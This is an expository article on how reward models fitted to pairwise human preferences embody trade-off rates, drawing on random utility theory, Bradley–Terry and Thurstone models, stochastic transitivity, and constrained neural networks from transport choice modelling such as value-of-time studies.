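# Random utility theory and trade-off rates in reward models learned from pairwise human preferences

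## Pairwise choices, utilities and trade-off rates

A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each answer to a prompt a single score. Developers fit it to pairwise comparisons, in which a person called an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They aim to make the model score the picked answers above the others, then use the scores to train a language model. Practitioners call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

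Scoring responses with a single number implies trade-off rates between their qualities, even if nobody intends it. If a factual error lowers the score and an extra minute of reading also lowers it, then some number of minutes lowers it as much as one error, and training on that score treats the two as equally bad. Economists have estimated such rates from people's choices since the 1970s, especially the rate between travel time and money, and most reward models are based on the same statistical model that economists standardly use. Whether economists' theory can make the rates inside a reward model coherent depends on what can be inferred about a score from comparisons, and on what "coherent" means.

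### Fitting the scores and using them

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number, the score s. For each comparison they compute the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer, and they adjust the network to reduce the loss

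−log σ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any score gap into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Training therefore adjusts the scores most on comparisons where the rejected answer currently scores higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and adds that the raw score is not an absolute measure of utility.

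The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change it. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. In a small worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), the recovered rewards were 0.76 too low in one situation and 0.10 too high in another, but every preference probability was still correct.

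Annotators often record how much better one answer is than the other, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which one they preferred. Meta added the strength of preference to the loss for its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. When strength is discarded, the size of the gap between two answers' scores depends on how reliably people choose one over the other and on an assumption about the noise in their choices.

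Once the reward model is ready, developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the objective as the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those it was fitted on; without it, training finds degenerate answers that happen to score high. The ideal solution has a simple form:

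new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers to the same prompt by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. Two answers with equal scores keep their old odds. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why trade-off rates matter beyond the reward model itself. They determine whether training encourages, discourages or leaves alone a given exchange of one quality for another.

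### From noisy utility to the Bradley–Terry formula

The loss assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It can be derived from an account of how people choose.

In a random utility model, each option has a utility, a number for how good it is to the chooser, which varies at random across people or occasions. The chooser picks the option with the highest utility. Most random utility models are less restrictive than reward models. In the narrower independent-noise model, each option has a fixed utility u, and the chooser picks the option with the highest u + ε, where the noise ε is drawn independently for each option from the same distribution. Bradley–Terry is the independent-noise model with Gumbel noise, for which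 the probability that ε is at most g is exp(−e^(−g)).

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a short route from this noise to the formula. If ε is Gumbel, then e^(−ε) follows the exponential distribution with rate 1, which is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. Multiplying by e^(−u(A)) gives e^(−(u(A) + ε)), a waiting time with rate e^(u(A)). The option with the highest noisy utility is the one with the shortest waiting time, so the choice between A and B amounts to a race between two clocks. Clock A rings first with a probability equal to its share of the combined rate:

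P(A over B) = e^(u(A)) / ( e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B)) ) = σ( u(A) − u(B) ).

With the score s in place of u, this is the probability inside the loss. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) explicitly equates the fixed part of utility in the economists' model with the reward in language-model training.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version with normal noise in 1927. The difference between two independent normal terms is also normal, so the probability becomes Φ(gap / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two noise terms. The two versions differ little for a pair of options. A utility gap of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.574 with standard Gumbel noise and 0.566 with normal noise of the same variance. The case for Gumbel noise is mostly convenience. TFResource's *Chapter 4 The Multinomial Logit Model*, a teaching text on travel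 choice, notes that it closely approximates the normal and yields a closed-form formula.

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden applied the Gumbel version, which economists call the logit, to travel choices. In his model, travellers choose among car, bus and train, and the utility of each option depends on measurable attributes such as travel time and cost. The work earned him a share of the 2000 Nobel prize in economics. According to the official background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, psychologists treated each person's choice as random in itself, whereas McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and used the noise to represent whatever the analyst cannot see, including differences in taste. Both interpretations give the same formula, so a probability of 0.574 may describe either one annotator who wavers or a group in which about 57% firmly prefer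 A and the rest firmly prefer B.

### The trade-off rate

The trade-off rate between two attributes is the amount of one that exactly makes up for one unit of the other. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. To compute it, write utility as a function u of the attributes, and change attribute a by a small amount da and attribute b by db. Utility changes by

(∂u/∂a) da + (∂u/∂b) db.

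Setting this to zero gives the change in b that cancels the change in a, db = −(∂u/∂a)/(∂u/∂b) × da. The trade-off rate is the ratio of the two partial derivatives, and the minus sign is there because the two changes must have opposite effects on u.

Suppose a reward model lowers an answer's score by 1.2 for each factual error and by 0.3 for each minute of reading. The trade-off rate is −1.2 / −0.3 = 4, so one error lowers the score as much as 4 minutes of reading. An answer with 1 error that takes 2 minutes to read scores −1.8. An answer with no errors that takes 6 minutes also scores −1.8, so the model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. If the error-free answer took 7 minutes instead, it would score −2.1, and the model would predict that annotators prefer the shorter answer with probability σ(0.3) = 0.574.

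Now double both weights, to −2.4 per error and −0.6 per minute.

| First answer | Second answer | P(first preferred), original weights | P(first preferred), doubled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 error, 2 minutes | 0 errors, 6 minutes | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 error, 2 minutes | 0 errors, 7 minutes | 0.574 | 0.646 |
| 0 errors, 2 minutes | 1 error, 2 minutes | 0.769 | 0.917 |

Choices become more predictable wherever the scores differ, but the even split stays where it was, and the rate is still 4.

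Applying any smooth, strictly increasing function g to u, such as doubling it, leaves the trade-off rates unchanged everywhere. If v = g(u), the chain rule gives ∂v/∂a = g′(u) × ∂u/∂a and ∂v/∂b = g′(u) × ∂u/∂b, so g′(u) cancels from their ratio.

Trade-off rates can be recovered from pairwise comparisons because each rate is a ratio of derivatives of the fitted score. Nobody observes how noisy annotators are, and a small utility gap with little noise produces the same choices as a large gap with much noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that, in a model whose noise scale varies from prompt to prompt, two-way choices identify only the utility gap divided by that scale, meaning that enough such choices would determine this quotient but not the gap or the scale separately. The fitted score is thus utility in unknown units, which cancel when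 the ratio is taken within one prompt. Prompt-specific constants also drop out, because their derivatives are zero.

The cancellation holds only if the attributes do not affect the noise. If annotators judged long answers more carelessly than short ones, an extra minute would change both the utility of an answer and the randomness of the choice, and the fitted weight on minutes would mix the two effects.

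In the example, the rate is 4 everywhere because the score is a weighted sum. A neural network's score can be nonlinear, so that one error changes the score as much as 4 minutes do in a short answer about cooking, but as much as 40 minutes do in one about drug doses. The definition still gives a rate, but a local one, valid for small changes around a particular answer to a particular prompt. Attributes that come in whole units, such as errors, need a finite comparison instead of a derivative, namely the number of minutes that would restore the score after one more error.

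### The value of travel time

The best-known rate of this kind is the value of travel time, the amount of money travellers would pay to save an hour. In a fitted travel model, it is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. If a minute of travel lowers utility by 0.03 and a dollar of cost lowers it by 0.10, a minute is worth 30 cents and an hour $18. More generally, NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* slides define willingness to pay for an attribute as its coefficient divided by the coefficient on income.

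Governments use the figure because transport projects cost money and mostly save time. With the invented weights above, a bypass that saves 10,000 drivers 5 minutes each on 250 days a year yields $3.75 million a year in time savings, which officials can set against the cost of building it. Without a rate they would have to compare hours with dollars by feel, and might do so differently for each project. Money serves here as the common measure, the attribute in which analysts express the value of all the others. (Economists call it the numeraire.)

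### What "coherent" can mean

People who ask for coherent trade-off rates may want any of three properties, and a reward model can have one without the others.

Trade-off rates are internally consistent when the rate from A to B times the rate from B to C equals the rate from A to C. If the example also has a penalty of 0.6 for each claim without a source, one error is worth 2 unsourced claims and one unsourced claim is worth 2 minutes, so one error is worth 2 × 2 = 4 minutes, as before. The product (∂u/∂a)/(∂u/∂b) × (∂u/∂b)/(∂u/∂c) always reduces to (∂u/∂a)/(∂u/∂c) as long as no derivative in a denominator is zero. Any single smooth score therefore has consistent rates at any given answer, even if it comes from a badly wrong reward model.

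Trade-off rates are well-behaved when they have the right sign, are finite, and do not change much when developers retrain the model. Giving each answer a single score does not guarantee any of these properties. If the fitted weight on minutes shrinks from −0.3 to −0.003, one error counts as much as 400 minutes of reading time. If the weight becomes +0.01, extra reading time counts as a benefit, and a writer could make up for an error by adding text that takes two hours to read. Either change may have little effect on the model's accuracy when it compares answers of similar length, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss both.

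Faithful rates match exchanges that the people concerned would accept. This is the hardest property to check, and good predictions do not establish it. Before the BART rail system opened around San Francisco Bay, McFadden's team predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. A reward model that usually picks the annotators' favourite could similarly misjudge how people trade errors against minutes.

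Since about 2018, choice modellers, largely in transport research, have constrained neural networks to respect economic theory so that the trade-off rates derived from the networks make sense. This work is the source of the hopeful view that the same constraints should work for reward models, which use the same choice formula.

Critics raise three objections. The first is that people differ. Rawat argues that pooling many evaluators' comparisons produces a score that depends on who was sampled and how the model combines their judgments, rather than a neutral human preference. The second is that annotators contradict themselves. Lambert notes that preferences drift, for instance while a person labels many examples in a row, although the fitting procedure treats each judgment as independent. The third is that most of the goods at stake, such as accuracy and politeness, have no price, so modellers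 lack the common measure and partial check that fares provide in studies of travel choices.

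## What random utility theory requires of pairwise choices

All three objections depend on how strictly random utility theory constrains the data, which varies widely between versions. The broadest version allows a cycle in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles, and under it the choice probabilities for any two of these pairs determine the third.

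### Any random utility model

In its general form, a random utility model is a probability distribution over rankings. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) defines it for a population in which everyone holds a strict ranking of all the options and picks the highest-ranked one available. The probability of choosing A over B is then the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. The rankings may belong to different people or to one person at different times.

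Consider three statements: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking makes all three true, because that would be a cycle, and no ranking makes all three false, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true. Averaging over the rankings gives

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Psychologists usually write the upper bound as the triangle inequality, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. Relabelling the options gives the lower bound.

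Data can look orderly and still break this rule. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a dissertation adviser who picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. The adviser therefore picks the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time, and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. If the adviser started each day at a different place on campus and always chose the nearest option, the same first two rates would require picking the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

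Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) write in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that, for up to five options, the general theory requires only that pairwise probabilities satisfy the triangle inequalities. If every triple of options satisfies them, some distribution over rankings produces those probabilities.

With six options this stops being true. Call the answers X1, X2, X3, Y1, Y2 and Y3. Suppose annotators always prefer each Y to the two X's with a different number, and split evenly on every other pair. Every triple passes. But a ranking that put X1 above Y1 and X2 above Y2 would have to run X1, Y1, X2, Y2 and back to X1, which is impossible. The same holds for any other two numbers, so a ranking can put at most one X above the Y with its own number. The probabilities that X1 beats Y1, X2 beats Y2 and X3 beats Y3 can therefore sum to at most 1,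 but here each is 0.5, so they sum to 1.5.

The list of extra conditions quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of options grows. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) reports that a complete list was known only for up to seven options, and that the list for eight has at least 488,602,996 inequalities. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) cites a proof by Peter Fishburn and Jean-Claude Falmagne that no finite set of simple conditions suffices for every number of options.

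Researchers can test the theory without the list by searching for the distribution over rankings whose predictions come closest to the observed frequencies, then checking whether the remaining distance is larger than sampling error would explain. This search was slow until recently because n options have n! possible rankings. Chang and colleagues turn the hardest step into finding a shortest path through a network of subsets, and their method can handle up to 35 options on a desktop computer with 32 GB of graphics memory.

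The theory has further tests, but they need choices from sets of three or more. One is regularity: adding an option must never raise the probability of choosing an option that was already there. The Block–Marschak inequalities generalise this. For every option x and every set D that contains it, they require

Σ (−1)^(|E| − |D|) P(x from E) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all sets E that contain D, and |E| is the number of options in E. With three options, taking x = A and D = {A, B} gives

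P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, B, C}) ≥ 0,

which is regularity. Taking D = {A} gives

1 − P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, C}) + P(A from {A, B, C}) ≥ 0.

If the theory holds, each left-hand side is the probability of a ranking or a group of rankings, so it cannot be negative. The first is the probability of the ranking CAB, and the second is the probability that A comes last. Falmagne proved in 1978 that the full set of these inequalities is sufficient as well as necessary for the theory to hold, provided the analyst observes choices from every possible set of options.

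Developers who collect only pairwise comparisons cannot use these tests. If they also collect only two answers per prompt, they cannot use the triangle inequality, which needs three. Any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 are then compatible with every model discussed here, including Bradley–Terry, and the data can conflict only with assumptions that link prompts, such as a shared penalty for errors.

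### Independent noise and strong stochastic transitivity

An independent-noise model is also a random utility model, since each draw of the noise ranks the options, but it is far more restrictive. The difference between two noise terms has the same symmetric distribution for every pair. It follows that P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)), where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), and the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps. This gives strong stochastic transitivity:

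if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ max{ P(A over B), P(B over C) }.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) traces the condition to the assumption that choice probabilities reflect only the options' positions on a one-dimensional scale. That assumption also restricts pairwise choices among four options. If A beats B more often than C beats D, then A's utility minus B's is greater than C's minus D's. Rearranging that inequality shows that A must beat C at least as often as B beats D.

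People's choices often violate strong transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an old example about a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A second bicycle, identical except for a bell, is clearly better than the first, but the child still cannot decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as often as over the plain bicycle.

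They also reproduce a result from 1969, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates which of two rectangles was larger. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and inmates chose each about equally often when the two were paired. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. Inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Strong transitivity requires the two percentages to be equal.

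The same thing could happen with written answers and distort trade-off rates. On the log-odds scale that Bradley–Terry uses, 85% is a gap of 1.73 and 67% is a gap of 0.71, so the same difference in area looks almost two and a half times as large when the shapes are similar. Suppose most comparisons involving factual errors were between lightly edited copies of one answer, while most comparisons involving length were between unrelated answers. A Bradley–Terry fit would then tend to overstate how many minutes an error is worth, even if every annotator had the same values.

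He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this by dividing the utility gap by a distance d, which is larger for options that are harder to compare:

P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) ).

They prove that pairwise probabilities over a finite set have this form exactly when they are moderately transitive: if A is chosen over B, and B over C, at least half the time, then P(A over C) is either greater than the smaller of those two probabilities or equal to both. The model and the general random utility model overlap, but neither contains the other. An analyst can still recover trade-off rates from even splits, because F(0) = 1/2 whatever the distance, so two options that split choices evenly have equal utility. But the analyst cannot read the size of a utility gap directly from the size of a majority.

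### Two uses of the term "random utility"

Some recent papers on AI use "random utility model" only for models with independent noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, define it as a comparison of latent scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, and state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition but false under the one used in economics, where, as Doignon and Saito note, the term refers to distributions over strict rankings. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls the narrower kind "RUM with i.i.d. errors".

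Rejecting random utility means different things under different definitions. Chawla and colleagues reject random utility, in their sense, for the choices of several language models, then fit a mixture in which each component has its own Bradley–Terry scores. That mixture is a random utility model in the economists' sense. They have ruled out a single scale with independent noise, so the choices could still come from several coherent sets of trade-offs. When Chang and colleagues reject random utility for two language models, they rule out every mixture of strict rankings, so no population of consistent choosers, however varied, would account for those data.

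### The Bradley–Terry condition

Bradley–Terry makes F the logistic function, so the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in scores:

L(A, B) = ln[ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = s(A) − s(B).

Around a cycle, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Therefore

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0,

and the same holds for longer cycles. When annotators have compared every pair, the condition is also sufficient. Give one answer a score of 0, and give every other answer its log-odds against that one. If all the cycle sums are zero, the difference between any two scores equals the log-odds between those answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the requirement as a ratio: for each prompt there must be a positive function h such that the odds of answer y over answer y′ are h(y)/h(y′).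 Setting h = e^s gives the condition on log-odds.

To compare the models, suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8.

| Model | P(A over C) must be |
|---|---|
| Any random utility model | at least 0.40 |
| Moderate utility model | more than 0.60 |
| Any independent-noise model | at least 0.80 |
| Independent normal noise, equal variances | 0.863 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.857 |

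Random utility theory in general allows a majority to prefer C to A here. If the noise is independent, a large majority must prefer A to C, and specifying the noise distribution fixes the exact size of that majority. The shape of the distribution matters much less than the assumption of independence.

### The two-thirds cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the classical way to produce this pattern, with three equal groups:

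| Share of people | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | ABC | yes | yes | no |
| 1/3 | BCA | no | yes | yes |
| 1/3 | CAB | yes | no | yes |

Nobody in this population is confused or inconsistent. One person can also produce the pattern. In a second example from Regenwetter and colleagues, an adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearest meeting place, so the adviser has the same three rankings, one for each day.

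The data satisfy the general theory because a distribution over rankings produces them. The three probabilities sum to 2, the most the theory allows, and this is enough to identify the groups. No ranking can make all three statements true, so the sum reaches 2 only if every ranking that anyone holds makes exactly two of them true. Only ABC, BCA and CAB do so, and only equal shares make each probability 2/3.

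Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no scalar reward can fit all three comparisons. The log-odds of 2/3 are ln 2, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, about 2.08, instead of 0. Choosing another noise distribution does not help, because any independent-noise model would need s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which is impossible.

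Training still returns scores, but they depend on which comparisons the developers collected. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts even splits. If the developers never compare C with A, the best fit puts A's score ln 2 above B's and B's ln 2 above C's. This matches the true probabilities for the two observed pairs exactly, but it predicts that A beats C with probability 4/5, when the true probability is 1/3.

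A more capable network does not remove the conflict. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss exactly into two parts, one from answers that the network's internal representation does not distinguish and one from preferences that no set of scores can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes cycles that a cruder representation would have hidden.

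Developers could settle for a score that only agrees with majorities. Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures a preference if the answer most people prefer always has the higher reward. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no cycle of majorities, and that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Song and colleagues state the condition as weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time. This condition neither implies the general theory nor follows from it. The two-thirds cycle satisfies the triangle inequality, but no reward agrees with all its majorities. A reward can agree with the majorities of the adviser with the 90%, 90% and 70% choices, even though those choices break the triangle inequality.

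Agreement with majorities is also a weak guide to trade-off rates. If a majority accepts 3 extra minutes of reading to remove an error, and a majority refuses 6, a score with any rate between 3 and 6 minutes per error agrees with both. A single possible cycle is enough to show that the general theory does not guarantee a score, though how often human judgments form cycles is an empirical question.

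### Why one score gives internally consistent rates

A reward model fitted to the two-thirds cycle would still have internally consistent trade-off rates. The rate from attribute a to attribute b, R(a, b), is the ratio u_a/u_b of the score's partial derivatives. Wherever a single score is differentiable and its partial derivatives are not zero, R(a, b) × R(b, c) = R(a, c), because u_b cancels.

The proof uses no data, so the result holds for a model fitted to careful judgments, contradictory judgments or coin flips, and for an untrained network with random weights.

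The logarithm of |R(a, b)| is ln|u_a| − ln|u_b|, so the logarithms of the rates' absolute values sum to zero around any cycle of attributes, just as Bradley–Terry log-odds sum to zero around any cycle of answers. People's choices can violate the condition on answers but not the condition on attributes, because the latter follows from the form of the model.

The guarantee requires a single score. Suppose a team estimates each rate in a separate study and finds that one error is worth 4 minutes of reading time, one unsourced claim is worth 2 minutes, and one error is worth 3 unsourced claims. A writer could trade an error for 3 unsourced claims, trade those claims for 6 more minutes, and then put an error back to save 4 minutes. Each step is an even trade at one of the estimated rates, but the answer ends up with the same number of errors and unsourced claims and takes 2 minutes longer to read.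 Under a single score that falls with reading time, at least one of those steps would lower the score.

The rates are thus internally consistent because they come from one score, but they can still vary widely and even change sign from sample to sample. If annotators choose at random, the true weights on errors and minutes are both zero, and the fitted weights are sampling error. One sample might give weights of −0.004 per error and −0.001 per minute, for a rate of 4 minutes per error. The next might give −0.004 and +0.002, for a rate of −2, although the rates within each sample would still be consistent with each other.

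The general theory also doesn't imply that a population has a single trade-off rate. Suppose half the annotators would accept up to 2 extra minutes of reading to remove an error, and the other half up to 8. Everyone has a consistent ranking, so the general theory holds. Everyone chooses the longer, error-free answer when it takes less than 2 extra minutes, half do so between 2 and 8 minutes, and nobody does beyond 8. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model is then fitted to these choices, with a score that is a weighted sum of errors and minutes. If half the comparisons involve 3 extra minutes and half involve 9, the model predicts an even split at 3 minutes, so the estimated rate approaches 3 minutes per error. If they involve 1 and 7 extra minutes instead, the estimate approaches 7, and no annotator has either rate.

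## The case for constrained neural utility functions

Choice modellers argue that neural networks predict choices better than hand-written utility functions do, and that constraints drawn from economics make the networks' trade-off rates usable. A single smooth score already has internally consistent rates, so modellers use the constraints to give the rates the right signs and keep their values stable and finite. Most of their evidence comes from travel surveys, where cost is one of the attributes and the rate of most interest is the value of time.

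### Accurate networks with implausible values of time

The weighted sums in conventional choice models are easy to interpret, but the weights can be badly biased if an attribute's effect is nonlinear, for example if the tenth dollar of cost matters less than the first. A neural network can fit nonlinear effects without a modeller specifying their shape.

Networks also fit easily into the economists' framework. When there are more than two options, Gumbel noise makes the probability of choosing option k

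P(k) = e^(V_k) / Σ_j e^(V_j),

where V_k is the fixed part of option k's utility and the sum runs over all available options. Machine learning researchers call the same formula the softmax, and it is the last step of most networks that sort inputs into categories. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, therefore treated the numbers that enter this step as utilities and computed trade-off rates from the network's derivatives.

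Their data came from a 2017 survey in Singapore, in which 2,073 people chose among walking, public transport, ride sharing, driving and a self-driving car. They tried 100 network configurations and kept the most accurate, which had five hidden layers. Then they trained it 100 times on the same data, so the runs differed only because of randomness in training. On average, these networks predicted choices 5 to 8 percentage points more accurately than a logit with linear utilities.

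The values of time from the 100 runs varied widely, and some were negative, implying that travellers would pay for longer trips. Accuracy was little help in choosing among the runs. Three predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of the test choices correctly but implied very different responses to the cost of driving. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, the probability started to rise once the cost passed $25, where the survey had few observations. Within a single run, the median traveller had a plausible value of time, about $27 an hour, but a sizeable share of travellers had negative values.

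Predictive accuracy depends on the level of utility, but a trade-off rate depends on its slopes, which can be far off even when the level is nearly right. Suppose true utility falls by 0.03 per minute and 0.10 per dollar, so an hour is worth $18, and a network adds a ripple of 0.05 × sin(4 × cost). The ripple changes an option's utility by at most 0.05, which by itself moves the probability of choosing that option over another by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the slope of utility in cost becomes −0.10 + 0.20 × cos(4 × cost), which swings between −0.30 and +0.10 every $1.57. The implied value of time is $6 an hour where the slope is steepest, grows without limit as the slope rises toward zero, and is negative where the slope is positive.

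Wang, Wang and Zhao found that averaging over all 100 runs gave smoother curves and more sensible trade-off rates. But even on the average curve, driving became slightly more likely as its cost rose above $25. Later researchers instead built economic constraints into the network or its training.

### Networks that output the weights of a linear utility

TasteNet, the design in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020), keeps utility linear in the attributes of the options and uses a network only for the weights. If x₁, x₂ and so on are an option's attributes and z describes the traveller by age, income, trip purpose and the like, then

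V = β₁(z) x₁ + β₂(z) x₂ + …,

where the network takes z and returns all the β's. Two travellers with different incomes can have different weights on cost, but each traveller's weights stay the same however long or expensive the trip is.

The modeller can fix the sign of a weight by passing the network's raw output r through an exponential, as in β = −e^r. The value of time is then

β_time / β_cost = e^(r_time − r_cost),

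which is positive and finite whatever the network returns. Raw outputs of −3.5 for time and −2.3 for cost give a value of e^(−1.2) = $0.30 a minute, or $18 an hour. For another traveller, outputs of −3.0 and −2.6 would give about $40 an hour.

The form of the constraint matters. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, used 10,000 trips from a Chicago travel survey to compare the exponential with a rule that replaces any weight of the wrong sign with zero. Raising an option's cost clearly lowered its predicted probability in 99.9% of test cases with the exponential, but in only 42.6% with the other rule. Under that rule, a higher cost never raised the probability but often left it flat, and a value of time is undefined when the weight on cost is zero.

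*A Neural-embedded Choice Model* tested TasteNet on the Swissmetro survey, which most later studies in this field also use. In this 1998 Swiss survey, 1,192 travellers each chose nine times between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed magnetic-levitation underground. Aouad and Désir (2022) later tested TasteNet on the same survey in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*. It predicted 78.2% of the choices correctly, compared with 62.3% for a plain logit.

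On the Chicago trips, however, Feng and colleagues found that TasteNet with the exponential constraint fitted the test data slightly worse than the logit did, and much worse than an unconstrained deep network. TasteNet's utility is still a weighted sum of the attributes, so it cannot represent a nonlinear effect of cost.

### Monotone networks and penalties on wrong signs

In a monotone network, the effect of cost on utility can vary in size but not change direction. One way to build such a network is to use the negative of cost as an input, allow no negative weights on any path from that input to the utility, and use only activation functions that never decrease. By the chain rule, the derivative of utility with respect to the negative of cost is then a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so a higher cost can never raise utility. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (Zhou, Cheng and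 colleagues, 2026) describes a related design, the lattice network, which guarantees the direction of selected effects by constraining its parameters. Even when the effect of cost has the right direction and the curve is smooth, trade-off rates can be very large, because they divide by the slope in cost, which can be close to zero.

Penalties are easier to add to an existing network. Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, generate pairs of artificial trips that differ only in one attribute, such as the cost of the train, which is higher by Δ in the second trip. The probability of taking the train should fall, so they add to the usual loss a penalty for every pair in which it rises:

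loss = −Σ log P(observed choice) + w Σ max( 0, [P(train | cost + Δ) − P(train | cost)] / Δ ).

The weight w sets how much a violation counts. The artificial trips need no recorded choices, so the modeller can give them prices that nobody in the survey faced. In their Swissmetro test, Haj Yahia and colleagues imposed 18 such conditions. Raising the travel time or cost of any of the three options had to lower the probability of that option and raise the probabilities of the other two.

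The penalty was applied to two kinds of network. In a fully connected network, every attribute can affect every option's utility, so the train's price can affect the car's utility. The other kind computes each option's utility from that option's own attributes and the traveller's characteristics.

| Model | Negative values of time: train | Swissmetro | Car | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no penalty | 24.7% | 31.2% | 28.0% | 70.1% |
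| Fully connected, with penalty | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69.1% |
| Separate utilities, no penalty | 4.0% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 69.4% |
| Separate utilities, with penalty | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 67.8% |
| Logit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.1% |

The penalty removed nearly all the negative values of time from the fully connected network and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, but extreme values remained. In the penalised network with separate utilities, the median value of time for car trips was 107 francs an hour but the mean was 2,746.6, because the slope of utility with respect to cost was very close to zero for a few trips. The penalty stops applying once a slope reaches zero, so it does not keep slopes away from zero.

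Feng and colleagues penalise derivatives of the wrong sign at the observed trips rather than at artificial ones. They minimise the usual loss plus λ times the sum of those derivatives, and they constrain only how each option's attributes affect its own probability. In the large Chicago sample, a higher cost clearly lowered an option's probability in 88.8% of cases without the penalty and 99.0% with it. The penalty also slightly improved the fit to the test data.

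The benefit was greater when data were scarce. With only 1,000 Chicago trips for training and tuning, constraining the network raised the share from 66.4% to 98.5%. It also improved the log-likelihood of the test choices, which is closer to zero for better predictions, from −375.1 to −367.9. The conventional logit scored −380.2, worse than both networks.

They also tested prediction outside the range of the training data by sorting 10,000 London trips by the cost of driving, training on the cheapest 80% and testing on the rest. The unconstrained network responded correctly to the cost of public transport in just 18.5% of test cases. With the penalty applied to the utilities, this rose to 97.9%, and the log-likelihood improved from −1137.9 to −1108.4, compared with −1301.6 for the logit. These results are the strongest evidence that constraints can improve predictions as well as correct the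 signs, because a small or narrow sample may not show that people dislike paying more.

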